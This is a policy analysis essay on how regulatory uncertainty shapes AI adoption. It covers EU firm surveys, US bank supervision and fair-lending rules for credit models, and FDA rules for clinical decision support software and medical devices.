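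The reasons firms give are also a poor guide to causes. Markeviciute reports that Danish firms were the most likely to cite a lack of expertise, at 15.4%, yet Denmark had the EU's highest rate of AI use, at 42%. Firms probably notice what they lack when they or their competitors start working with AI. Greece's rate was 8.9% under the same AI Act, so doubt about the wording of that law can't explain much of the gap between the two countries, even if their authorities enforce it differently.

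### Do industries with more legal doubt use less AI?

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used Eurostat data on 24 industries in 15 EU countries for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 to test whether AI was less common where more firms cited an obstacle to using it. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and industries, and for skills, management and other regulation. Their main measure was the share of firms using at least three types of AI, which rose from about 3% in 2021 to 15% in 2025.

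In one industry-level study, industries with more legal uncertainty used AI less. That link almost disappeared after accounting for four other obstacles, grouped as "mismatch": a lack of expertise, a lack of data, incompatible systems and the view that AI isn't useful. An industry one standard deviation higher on legal uncertainty then used AI only 0.025 standard deviations less, with a margin of error nearly four times that size. The figure for the mismatch obstacles was 0.121, which was statistically significant.

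This does not prove that legal uncertainty had no effect. Firms that cite one obstacle tend to cite the others, so it is hard to separate the effect of each precisely. Answers on legal uncertainty, ethics and privacy are so closely correlated that Cette and colleagues combined them into a single score for much of their analysis.

On average over 2021 to 2024, industries with more legal, ethical and privacy worries used clearly less AI (a coefficient of −0.16), and so did industries where more firms cited cost. The mismatch obstacles made no difference in that period. In 2025, the mismatch obstacles had a large negative coefficient (−0.27), while neither cost nor legal, ethical and privacy worries had a significant one.

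Cette and colleagues explain this as a normal stage in the spread of a technology. Firms first worry about whether they are allowed to use it and can afford it, and later about whether they can make it work. There are at least two other explanations. Legal uncertainty may have fallen after the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, which settled many open questions. The product also changed, as cheap tools for writing and summarising text spread. A firm that can cancel such a tool next month has little reason to wait for a final rule, and the low price would also explain why cost stopped mattering.

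Each yearly comparison uses only 350 observations, so the reversal may be less sharp than it looks. Perceived obstacles may also rise because firms are adopting AI, as the Danish figures suggest. Cette and colleagues tried to address this by predicting each country's obstacles from those reported in other countries, and their results did not change. This reduces the problem but may not remove it, because worries and adoption often rise together across Europe.

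The researchers also found less AI use in digital industries in countries with stricter rules for digital markets. This finding is about the strictness of rules rather than their clarity, and the rules mostly concern competition. The countries differ so little in strictness that the researchers call the result only indicative.

The 2026 figures make it harder to believe that unclear rules are holding back AI use in general. In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, it rose by 17 percentage points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The Finnish figure is for spring 2026, before the EU adopted its postponement of the high-risk duties, so firms still did not know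 when those duties would start. AI use did not stall, though it might have grown faster under settled rules.

Much of this growth is probably in uses that the AI Act barely touches. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 42% of small and mid-sized EU firms in an October survey used AI or software that helps to manage staff. Customer service was the most common use, at 47% of these users, and only 2% of firms let the software make decisions entirely on its own. The article lists high costs and a shortage of skills as the obstacles to wider use. However, 36% of users monitored performance or productivity with these tools, and employment is one of the fields where the Act's heavier duties will apply. Uncertainty about the rules had not stopped those firms from using the tools, though most users described their use as limited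 and experimental.

### Surveys by firms with a stake

Law firms, consultancies, cloud companies and business lobbies have published many surveys in which executives blame unclear rules for slow adoption. These surveys are weak evidence, because their sponsors often sell compliance advice or want lighter rules, and because the executives tend not to distinguish unclear rules from strict ones.

Whittaker's *EU AI Act*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a survey of more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms in the EU. The survey suggested that at least 33% of AI systems could count as high-risk, while the European Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. If start-ups and officials read the same draft so differently, its scope was probably unclear. But the start-ups had classified their own products, and a high figure was useful to anyone arguing for a narrower law. The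 respondents also called the duties on high-risk systems a "significant challenge", which is a complaint about strict rules rather than unclear ones.

A 2024 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by Shen, found that 47% of executives considered regulatory uncertainty a top barrier to AI adoption. Deloitte sells advice on regulation, but the figure need not be exaggerated for executives who have considered AI. Eurostat, which has nothing to sell, found that 53.6% of firms that had considered AI and not adopted it gave unclear rules as a reason. Those firms were about 6% of all firms in its survey, and most of them gave other reasons too, so Deloitte's 47% is not the share of firms that unclear rules have stopped from adopting AI.

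## Which AI systems do banks and lenders deploy when supervisors' expectations are unclear?

Banks tend to use AI first for internal work, cybersecurity and fraud detection, and they have good reasons to use only models they can explain for lending decisions. Most of that caution comes from strict but well-understood duties. Unclear expectations have probably mattered more for generative AI, such as chatbots, and for agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. In April 2026 US bank regulators left both out of their guidance on models without saying what would apply to them instead.

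Regulators routinely inspect banks, unlike most of the firms in Eurostat's surveys. An examiner can ask for a model's documentation before anyone has complained, and a poor rating can delay a merger. A bank choosing an AI system therefore worries more about what examiners will ask to see next year than about how a court will interpret a statute.

### How a bank checks a model

Model risk management is a bank's procedures for testing, documenting and monitoring the models it relies on. The main US text on it was a 2011 Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, until SR 26-2 replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes these procedures.

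If a bank wants a model to predict which loan applicants will default, its developers write down the model's purpose, choose the data and test the model on loans it hasn't seen. The bank adds the model to an inventory and judges its materiality, which reflects how the bank uses the output and how much business depends on it. Validators then check whether the design makes sense and compare the predictions with actual defaults, normally before the bank first uses the model. After launch, staff check whether the predictions have become less accurate, as they might in a recession. The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and senior enough to force changes.

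These steps are easier with a simple model. A validator can read a scorecard with a dozen inputs line by line and notice if a longer credit history lowers an applicant's score. She can't do that with a model with a thousand decision trees, so she has to rely on indirect tests. Under SR 26-2, validators can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others where examining its theory is impractical. But complexity also counts as a source of risk under the letter, so the opaque model requires more work.

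A bank that buys a model from a supplier should still understand the model's design and check its results, even if the supplier refuses to share its code or data.

### Why a simple model makes a refusal easier to explain

For decades, two US laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, have required lenders to tell people why they were refused credit or charged more. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), the notice must explain the principal reasons specifically and accurately, even when the lender uses a machine-learning model. The law doesn't prescribe a method for finding the reasons. This hardly matters with a simple scorecard, but different methods can produce different reasons when the model is opaque.

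Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance of default is 12% or less. The model predicts 4% for an applicant with no problems on her application, and 20% for one with high debts, a short credit history and a recent missed payment. If the second applicant's only problem were high debts, her predicted chance would be 10%, and if it were either of the others, 5%. High debts with one of the others would make it 11%. But a short history with a missed payment would make it 18%, because the bank would have little else to judge her by.

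The bank could measure how much each problem mattered in at least three reasonable ways:

| Method (effect in percentage points) | High debts | Short history | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the problem to a clean application | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the problem from her application | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Average over every order of adding the problems | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The last row shows Shapley values, a popular way to explain machine-learning models. The first method ranks her debts as the main reason, and the other two rank them as the least important. If the bank gives her debts as the reason and she pays them off, her predicted risk falls only to 18% and the bank refuses her again. Without either the short history or the missed payment, her predicted risk would have been 11% and she would have received the loan.

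In a scorecard where each problem adds a fixed number of points, all three methods give the same result. The bank could also add a line to the scorecard for the combination of a short history and a missed payment, which would capture the pattern and let the bank name it in the notice. An opaque model can comply too, but the bank must first show that its method of explanation is reliable for that model. FinRegLab's framework includes this kind of validation. The legal ambiguity therefore mainly affects the opaque model.

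### How much accuracy the simple model costs

The best-known comparisons suggest that opaque models offer banks a modest gain, which may not justify the extra work. Using more than 50,000 real credit exposures and the European Central Bank's requirements, Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas (2023) found in *Cost of Explainability in AI* that the best opaque model earned 15 to 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more per year than the best model that people could read directly. The gap widened for lenders that accepted more risk.

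On a loan book of $1 billion, that would be $1.5 million to $2 million a year, enough to pay for several validators. On a book of $50 million, it would be $75,000 to $100,000, which hiring one more employee could use up. A small lender may therefore choose the simple model even if its supervisor's expectations are clear. The comparison rests on one dataset, and the gap may be larger with richer data, such as an applicant's bank transactions.

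Sometimes a model that anyone can inspect in full is nearly as accurate as an opaque one. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to explain models that predict whether people will repay home-equity credit. Chen, Rudin and colleagues entered a fully inspectable model and reported in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* that it was about as accurate as neural networks.

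Greater accuracy also creates a legal problem. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting defaults on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In the paper's model of the credit market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between groups, mainly because it could fit more complicated patterns and much less because it could infer race from other data. A lender that uses no data on race can therefore still widen these differences by adopting a more accurate model.

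### Which discrimination rules will apply?

In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but burdens one group more than another without good reason. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact cases. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then removed disparate impact from its examinations. Previously, examiners who found a disparity could lower a bank's compliance rating, require expensive remedies or refer the bank to the Justice Department, according to *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* on FindKnowDo. The commentary site welcomes the change as good for AI in lending.

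The change lowered the expected penalty for a national bank whose model produces a disparity, but it left the bank less sure of its long-term risk. Applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a loan refused in late 2026 could reach a court in 2031, under an administration with different views. An executive order also can't undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision accepting disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

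In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over an AI underwriting model that allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The anonymous *Regulated industry AI compliance overlay* cites the case as evidence that existing fair-lending law covers AI. *Developments in AI* (2026), a legal survey of financial services, reports that state legislatures have led the way on laws against discrimination by AI tools. Those laws may not last, however, as Colorado has repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination.

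A bank choosing a credit model now can keep its old scorecard, whose disparities it already knows. It can also adopt a more accurate model and test it for disparities, although a future plaintiff could demand the test records. Or it can adopt the new model without testing, which looks cheapest while federal examiners aren't asking for tests. This last option would be the least safe for borrowers, and the federal change made it more attractive. The published evidence doesn't show how many banks have chosen it.

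### What changed in April 2026

Banks treated the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, much like a binding rule, although it was never written as one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article argues that SR 11-7 suited statistical models that always give the same output for the same input, but that applying it rigidly to large language models created uncertainty that was slowing careful deployment.

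CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views* records that in March 2021 five federal agencies asked the public how financial institutions were using AI and whether any clarification would help. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported fears that this would lead to new rules and stifle machine learning in credit. By October 2025 a deregulatory administration was in office, and Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025) asked the government to clarify how its guidance on models and suppliers applies to AI, so that banks would adopt more of it. Four in five of the association's members hold more than $10 billion in assets. Whether large banks wanted clarity seems to have depended on how strict they expected it to be, so part of their complaint about uncertainty was about strictness.

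SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued together, eased the guidance. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They wrote that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", but added in a footnote that they can still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

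A bank that skips a validation step is therefore safe from criticism unless something goes wrong. This makes the guidance less like a checklist and more like a standard that regulators apply after the event. Craswell and Calfee's work on unclear standards implies that a bank that fears the penalty may keep following all of the old guidance, while one that expects few inspections may do much less.

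The guidance now covers only a "complex quantitative method" and excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. A bank could argue that a twelve-input scorecard, though statistical, isn't complex. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 made supervisors' expectations for generative and agentic AI both lighter and less clear. The agencies called these models "novel and rapidly evolving" and excluded them from the guidance, but added that a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to confront the risks. For example, a bank might use decision trees to score applicants and a language model to summarize their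 bank statements for a loan officer. SR 26-2 describes how to validate the decision trees but offers no method for the language model, though an applicant could lose the loan because of a bad summary as well as a bad score.

But the exclusion doesn't change credit law. If the summary leads to a refusal, the bank must still give the applicant accurate reasons, and a language model's account of its own reasoning is a poor basis for them. This is a good reason to keep generative AI out of the decision itself, however supervisors clarify the model guidance.

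The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December. A bank that delayed a project in April until the regulators had consulted is still waiting, and even a published request would only have started a process that might lead to guidance. As in Bernanke's model, the case for waiting is weaker when the answer is that far off.

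### What examiners began to ask

Examiners began asking banks about AI before anyone had told banks which answers would be acceptable. They were raising it in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defense and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were also pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious failure, they reported.

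Examiners' questions can influence a bank's choice of model even without a rule. A bank comparing a cheap Chinese model that it could run on its own computers with an American one now knows that an examiner may ask about the Chinese model. The bank has to prepare an answer even if that model is as good and exposes no data, so the American model is the easier choice, whether or not it is safer.

State regulators published their expectations first. On September 16, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) released a framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank lenders. It includes the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), and it also covers generative AI (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*).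 State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026).

The OCC issued its own framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on November 4, using the administration's new name for AI as the title. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It tells examiners to supplement their existing practices, not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and to judge a system mainly by what could go wrong. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

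This test gives banks a hint about which systems will attract supervisors' attention. Under the older approach, complexity was a warning sign. Under the OCC's approach, a bank can use a very advanced model for low-stakes work with light controls, but should expect harder questions about a basic model that moves money. Explainability still counts, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists it among the factors for classifying a use, along with the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the decision. According to the framework, opacity can also make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law.

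| Date | Issued by | For whom | Covers generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Federal Reserve and OCC | Banks and their examiners | Written before it existed |
| April 17, 2026 | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | Mostly banks above $30 billion | No |
| September 16, 2026 | CSBS | State examiners | Yes |
| November 4, 2026 | OCC | National bank examiners | Yes |

Banks will probably treat the OCC's framework as a set of expectations, although the OCC says that it sets none and that banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Most banks will want to know what the examiner is reading, and Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically follow such documents closely. The framework mostly lists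 things a bank "may" or "could" do, but a cautious compliance officer is likely to treat each of them as something she should be able to show.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not appear to have published anything similar. A state-chartered bank answers to one of them as well as to its state, so it has a published list of state questions but apparently no federal equivalent. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has mostly set out her views in speeches. In May she called for assessing whether supervisory guidance still suits AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). In July she said that using AI directly in credit decisions raises more substantial legal challenges than other uses, and that lower-risk uses should get lighter treatment, as Orrick (2026) reports. Federal Reserve staff are also helping the Financial Stability Board, an international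 body of regulators, finish a report on sound AI practices, according to Bowman's *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Lenient enforcement may not last. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to agentic AI, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). A bank that designs an AI agent to fit today's light supervision could have to rebuild it after an election.

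### Which uses come first

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% were already using AI. The most common uses were improving internal processes (41% of firms), cybersecurity (37%) and fraud detection (33%).

The firms rated 62% of their uses as low in materiality and only 16% as high. About 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but just 2% were fully autonomous. This pattern fits the irreversible-cost argument, since a firm can switch off an internal search tool more easily than a system that has been refusing loans for a year. But a sensible firm would be just as cautious with any new technology. The ratings may also understate materiality, because a firm that hopes for lighter checks has a reason to rate its own systems low.

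A third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% partly understood it, largely because of models from suppliers. Relying on suppliers therefore makes it harder to keep systems explainable. A bank may choose a readable credit model but also use a supplier's fraud model that nobody on its staff can explain.

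The British surveys also asked firms about legal barriers. In 2019 firms did not see regulation as a barrier to machine learning, although some wanted more guidance on interpreting existing rules. In 2022 almost half said that Bank of England or FCA rules constrained their use of machine learning, and a quarter blamed a lack of clarity in those rules. In 2024 firms rated data protection law as the biggest constraint, followed by rules on resilience, cybersecurity and third parties, and then by the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

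The 2022 answers suggest that about a quarter of firms felt constrained by unclear rules, and nearly as many felt constrained for some other reason, presumably what the rules required. The samples were small and differed between years, so the trend is less reliable than the 2022 split. The 2024 survey also came before banks began widely using AI agents, the systems for which current guidance is weakest.

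### Is it uncertainty, or something else?

Banks would probably use AI for internal work before credit even if every supervisor published complete rules. Several explanations other than regulatory uncertainty fit much of the same evidence.

One possible explanation is that banks need extra accuracy less in lending than in fraud detection. Fraud changes from week to week, so a model that spots new patterns quickly is valuable, and the bank soon learns whether a suspicious payment was genuine. Default takes months or years to appear, and old scorecards already predict it fairly well. The small gain that Dessain and colleagues measured supports this explanation. The difference in need also explains why banks accept opaque models for fraud detection, which a general fear of regulators would not explain. But banks must give a notice when they refuse a loan and usually don't have to give the same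 notice when they block a payment, so the two uses also differ in law.

Aging computer systems may also affect which AI banks deploy. In the 2019 British survey, firms named internal problems, such as old systems and poor data, as the biggest barriers to machine learning. These problems can delay any project that has to connect to a bank's core records. They don't explain very well the order in which banks adopted different uses of AI, because banks adopted fraud detection early even though it has to connect to live payments. But they may explain why a bank begins with a writing assistant, which needs almost no connection to other systems.

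Concern for its reputation can make a bank cautious even where the law doesn't. In 2019, customers accused Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card, of giving women lower credit limits than their husbands. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination but criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Goldman still spent more than a year under investigation and in the news. Clearer rules wouldn't have prevented the accusation, but a model whose decisions staff could explain to customers might have ended the dispute sooner.

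The duty to give reasons also gives lenders a lasting incentive to prefer explainable models, and this incentive doesn't come from uncertainty, because the duty's basic demand has been clear for decades. Uncertainty adds a smaller incentive, since lenders don't know which explanation method a regulator will accept or how a later administration will treat disparities. Many firms in the British survey were insurers and investment companies that make no loans, so credit would have ranked low among uses of AI even if every bank used AI for it.

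A cleaner test would compare banks just above and just below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2, before and after April 2026. If the old guidance held banks back from machine learning, those below the threshold should now adopt more of it. Even this test would mainly measure the effect of lighter supervision, because supervisors told the smaller banks that most of the guidance no longer concerned them, making expectations both clearer and less strict.

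### Lending that moves to other firms

When banks are cautious, people can still borrow from lenders that take no deposits, often called shadow banks. These lenders face fewer rules and no OCC examiners. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied how shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new US mortgages between 2007 and 2015.

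Economists studied four increases in the burden on banks that hit some places harder than others: changes to capital requirements, changes to the treatment of rights to collect mortgage payments, a wave of mortgage lawsuits, and the transfer of some lenders to the OCC's supervision when Congress closed a more lenient regulator. Banks lent less in the places where each increase affected them most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. The economists then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate that regulation explained about 60% of the growth in shadow banks and technology about 30%.

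These mostly made regulation stricter. The lawsuits came closest to creating uncertainty, because a bank couldn't know which old loans would lead to claims, but they also raised its expected costs. The study is therefore good evidence that heavier rules on banks move lending to other firms, but only suggestive evidence about the effect of unclear rules. An uncertain rule could have a weaker effect, since a new lender might hesitate to build a business on a regulatory difference that Congress could remove.

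The shift also changed the technology used to assess borrowers. Online lenders, which Buchak and colleagues call fintech lenders, charged 14 to 16 basis points more than other lenders, apparently for convenience. Standard measures such as credit scores explained less of the variation in their interest rates, which suggests that they were using other information. If banks keep to simple scorecards because examiners are watching, some applicants will end up with lenders whose models are more complex and less closely examined. Interest rates alone can't show whether those applicants get better or worse decisions.

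State-licensed mortgage companies are outside SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework, but they must still give applicants reasons for a refusal, and their state examiners now have the CSBS playbook. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) describes AI becoming part of routine state supervision for banks and other lenders. If states apply the playbook consistently, a lender would gain less by moving a loan model out of a bank, though a mortgage company licensed in forty states would still have to find out how each state uses it.

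## Which AI systems do hospitals and medical developers choose when device rules are unclear?

US hospitals mostly use AI that comes with their patient-record systems, and their use of predictive models has grown fastest in billing and scheduling, which medical device law doesn't cover. Unclear device rules are one plausible reason among several. The evidence that unclear rules affect developers is stronger. When regulators haven't published what they want to see for a new type of device, the first company to apply waits months longer for approval than the next one, and small companies tend to let others go first.

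The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can review a hospital's software only if it counts as a device, whereas bank supervisors can ask about any model a bank uses. Developers therefore have a strong reason to care which software counts as a device.

### When software counts as a device

Software that helps diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a medical device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some "clinical decision support", software that advises doctors and other health professionals. A program must pass four tests to qualify, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains them with dozens of examples.

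| Test | Passes this test | Fails this test |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns of repeated readings | Uses one blood glucose result from a laboratory | Checks a glucose monitor's readings every 30 minutes |
| Works from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines | Matches a diagnosis to current treatment guidelines | Builds a radiation treatment plan from CT scans |
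| Gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing their judgment | Ranks treatment options for glaucoma | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| Lets the professional check the basis for the recommendation | Lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guidelines it used and flags missing data | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing which facts mattered |

The fourth test is difficult for opaque models to pass. In the mammogram example, the developer trained its algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports how well it performs. But a doctor can't see which facts about her patient led to the suggestions, or whether the training cases resemble the women she treats, so the program counts as a device. A simple model can keep a medical product out of review altogether. It has a similar advantage in lending, where it makes a refusal easier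 to explain.

The FDA also considers urgency. It reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to check a recommendation, so it classifies an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device even if the alarm uses only ordinary records.

Getting a medical device through the FDA costs more when the device is riskier. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms. A moderate-risk device cost them $24 million on average and delayed sales by ten months, while a high-risk device cost $75 million. Software is probably cheaper to test than an implant, but even a fraction of those costs would matter to a start-up.

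### One recommendation or several?

The FDA took almost six years to settle on a reading of the exemption. Its timeline lists drafts in December 2017 and September 2019 and final guidance in September 2022. In the final guidance, the FDA interpreted the third test narrowly. A program that listed several treatments could pass, but the FDA considered one that named a single treatment to be a device. Covington, a law firm that advises medical companies, writes that this seemed to require developers to show a list every time, even when only one option was right.

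Suppose a tool for choosing antibiotics would earn its developer $40 million, and review as a device would cost $24 million. If the tool names one drug, the developer makes $16 million and starts selling ten months late. If it lists three drugs, the developer may avoid review, though the FDA might later object. Even if there is a 50% chance that an objection would force it to pay for the review, the developer expects $28 million. It would choose the list unless an objection would also cost it more than $24 million in lost sales.

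Listing two extra drugs may not help the patient. The FDA worries about "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A list might encourage a doctor to think about the choice, but it might also lead a tired doctor to pick a worse drug.

It is unclear how many developers designed their products this way. No named product appears to be on record as having gained extra options to stay outside the device category, and a developer that had added them would have little to gain by disclosing it. The indirect evidence is thin. *Understanding the FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (Maregowda, 2026), a blog post from the software vendor Ketryx, advises teams that built products under the 2022 guidance to check whether their reasons for classifying them still hold. In the interview study *Stuck in translation*, people involved with drug and device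 companies described a "caution first" culture and complained that unclear and complex regulation slowed digital health projects, but their complaint was not about redesigning products.

The FDA relaxed its position on January 6, 2026, and reissued the guidance with a small correction on January 29. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program passes the other tests, the agency now doesn't plan to enforce the device rules ("enforcement discretion"). A program can therefore recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Covington lawyers Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, call the revisions more measured than some had expected.

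The guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate". The closest it comes is an example in which a program may show a single diagnosis because the alternatives are "highly improbable". Suppose a program puts the chance of pneumonia at 94% and the chance of a blood clot in the lung at 4%. The clot is improbable, but a missed clot can kill, so many doctors would want the program to show it. A developer has to decide whether 4% is low enough to leave out, and the FDA could later disagree.

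The FDA did not change its interpretation of the third test, so a program that gives one recommendation is still legally a device, while a program that gives a list and passes the other tests is not. The agency has chosen not to enforce the device rules against single-recommendation programs, but it can reverse that choice without Congress, and more changes are likely. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner planned in January to scrap at least half of the agency's guidance documents on software and digital health and to introduce a new framework for AI. A cautious developer might therefore keep the list, even where a single recommendation would serve the doctor better.

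The boundary also affects what data a program uses. A program that reads a scan is a device, but the FDA may choose not to enforce device rules for one that drafts a summary and diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings, if the radiologist reviews and finalizes the draft. A company with a capable language model therefore has a good reason to build a report-writing tool instead of one that reads scans. The report-writing tool faces less scrutiny, but it will repeat any mistake in the radiologist's findings.

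Developers also have to guess what counts as urgent. Software that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours is a device, while software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can go unregulated. Covington notes that the FDA has not said where the line between them falls. The FDA's guidance also doesn't directly address newer products such as chatbots for doctors or automated prescription renewals, which Utah already allows in a state pilot.

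### The price of going first

A developer that accepts device status may still not know what evidence the FDA wants. Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured the resulting delay using device approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first device in each new product category spent 34% longer, or 7.2 months, in the approval process than the second, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the second.

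Stern considered two explanations for the delays: reviewers might need longer to understand a new technology, or applicants and reviewers might not know what an application should contain and how to judge it. She found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was. For example, the FDA first approved implantable defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, in 1983. From 1998 it put some modified versions in new product categories, and these still met delays despite the agency's years of experience with defibrillators, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. Stern concluded that there was "something more administrative in the delays" (Fierce Biotech, *Study*).

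The FDA issued guidance on nine types of device that set out what an application should contain and how reviewers would evaluate it. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the guidance came out, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The reduction was 6.6 months for stents that release a drug, 4.9 months for catheters that destroy faulty heart tissue and 2.8 months for heart valves.

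This is some of the best evidence on uncertainty in medicine, because the guidance explained the requirements without removing the need for approval. But the FDA chooses when to publish guidance, probably after it has handled several applications, so reviewers' growing experience may explain some of the saving. The guidance may also have reduced the evidence that firms had to submit, which would mean it loosened the rules as well as clarifying them. A study of approvals also misses devices whose developers gave up.

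*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) estimates that the delay costs more than 7% of what it takes to bring a new high-risk device to market. Firms seem to take this into account when they choose products. The share of firms short of money was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among the firms that followed them. FDAnews reports that small firms were 6.9% to 17.2% of pioneers in devices but 36.4% to 54.5% in drugs, where the FDA has decades of settled procedure. Small firms can be first when the regulatory path is well established, although drugs and devices differ in many other ways.

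Waiting for clear rules has option value, but a device company may not learn the FDA's requirements until a rival applies. A lender waiting for a legislature, by contrast, will get its answer whether or not it deploys anything. If every device company waits, none learns what the FDA requires, and the new type of product never arrives.

The same logic should apply to AI software. A company developing a type of program the FDA has never reviewed would have to help establish what counts as good evidence, while a company improving an established type can follow earlier applicants. Uncertainty therefore favors new versions of familiar products. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's distinction to medical software in Europe and finds that not knowing the rules can keep manufacturers, especially start-ups, out of the market.

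### Lighter rules and better evidence

Lowering the FDA's requirements is different from clarifying them. Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower risk class with similar types that kept their classification. Firms had difficulty predicting when the FDA would reclassify a device type. For example, it took nearly a decade to reclassify soft contact lenses.

When devices moved from the high-risk class to the moderate one, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315%, and the number of first-time entrants rose by 600%. Moving devices from the moderate class to the lowest one, where firms generally only have to register, had a modest effect on patents but brought 72% more new entrants, and prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. Innovation increased most among smaller firms with less regulatory experience, the same kind of firm that Stern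 found to be hesitant.

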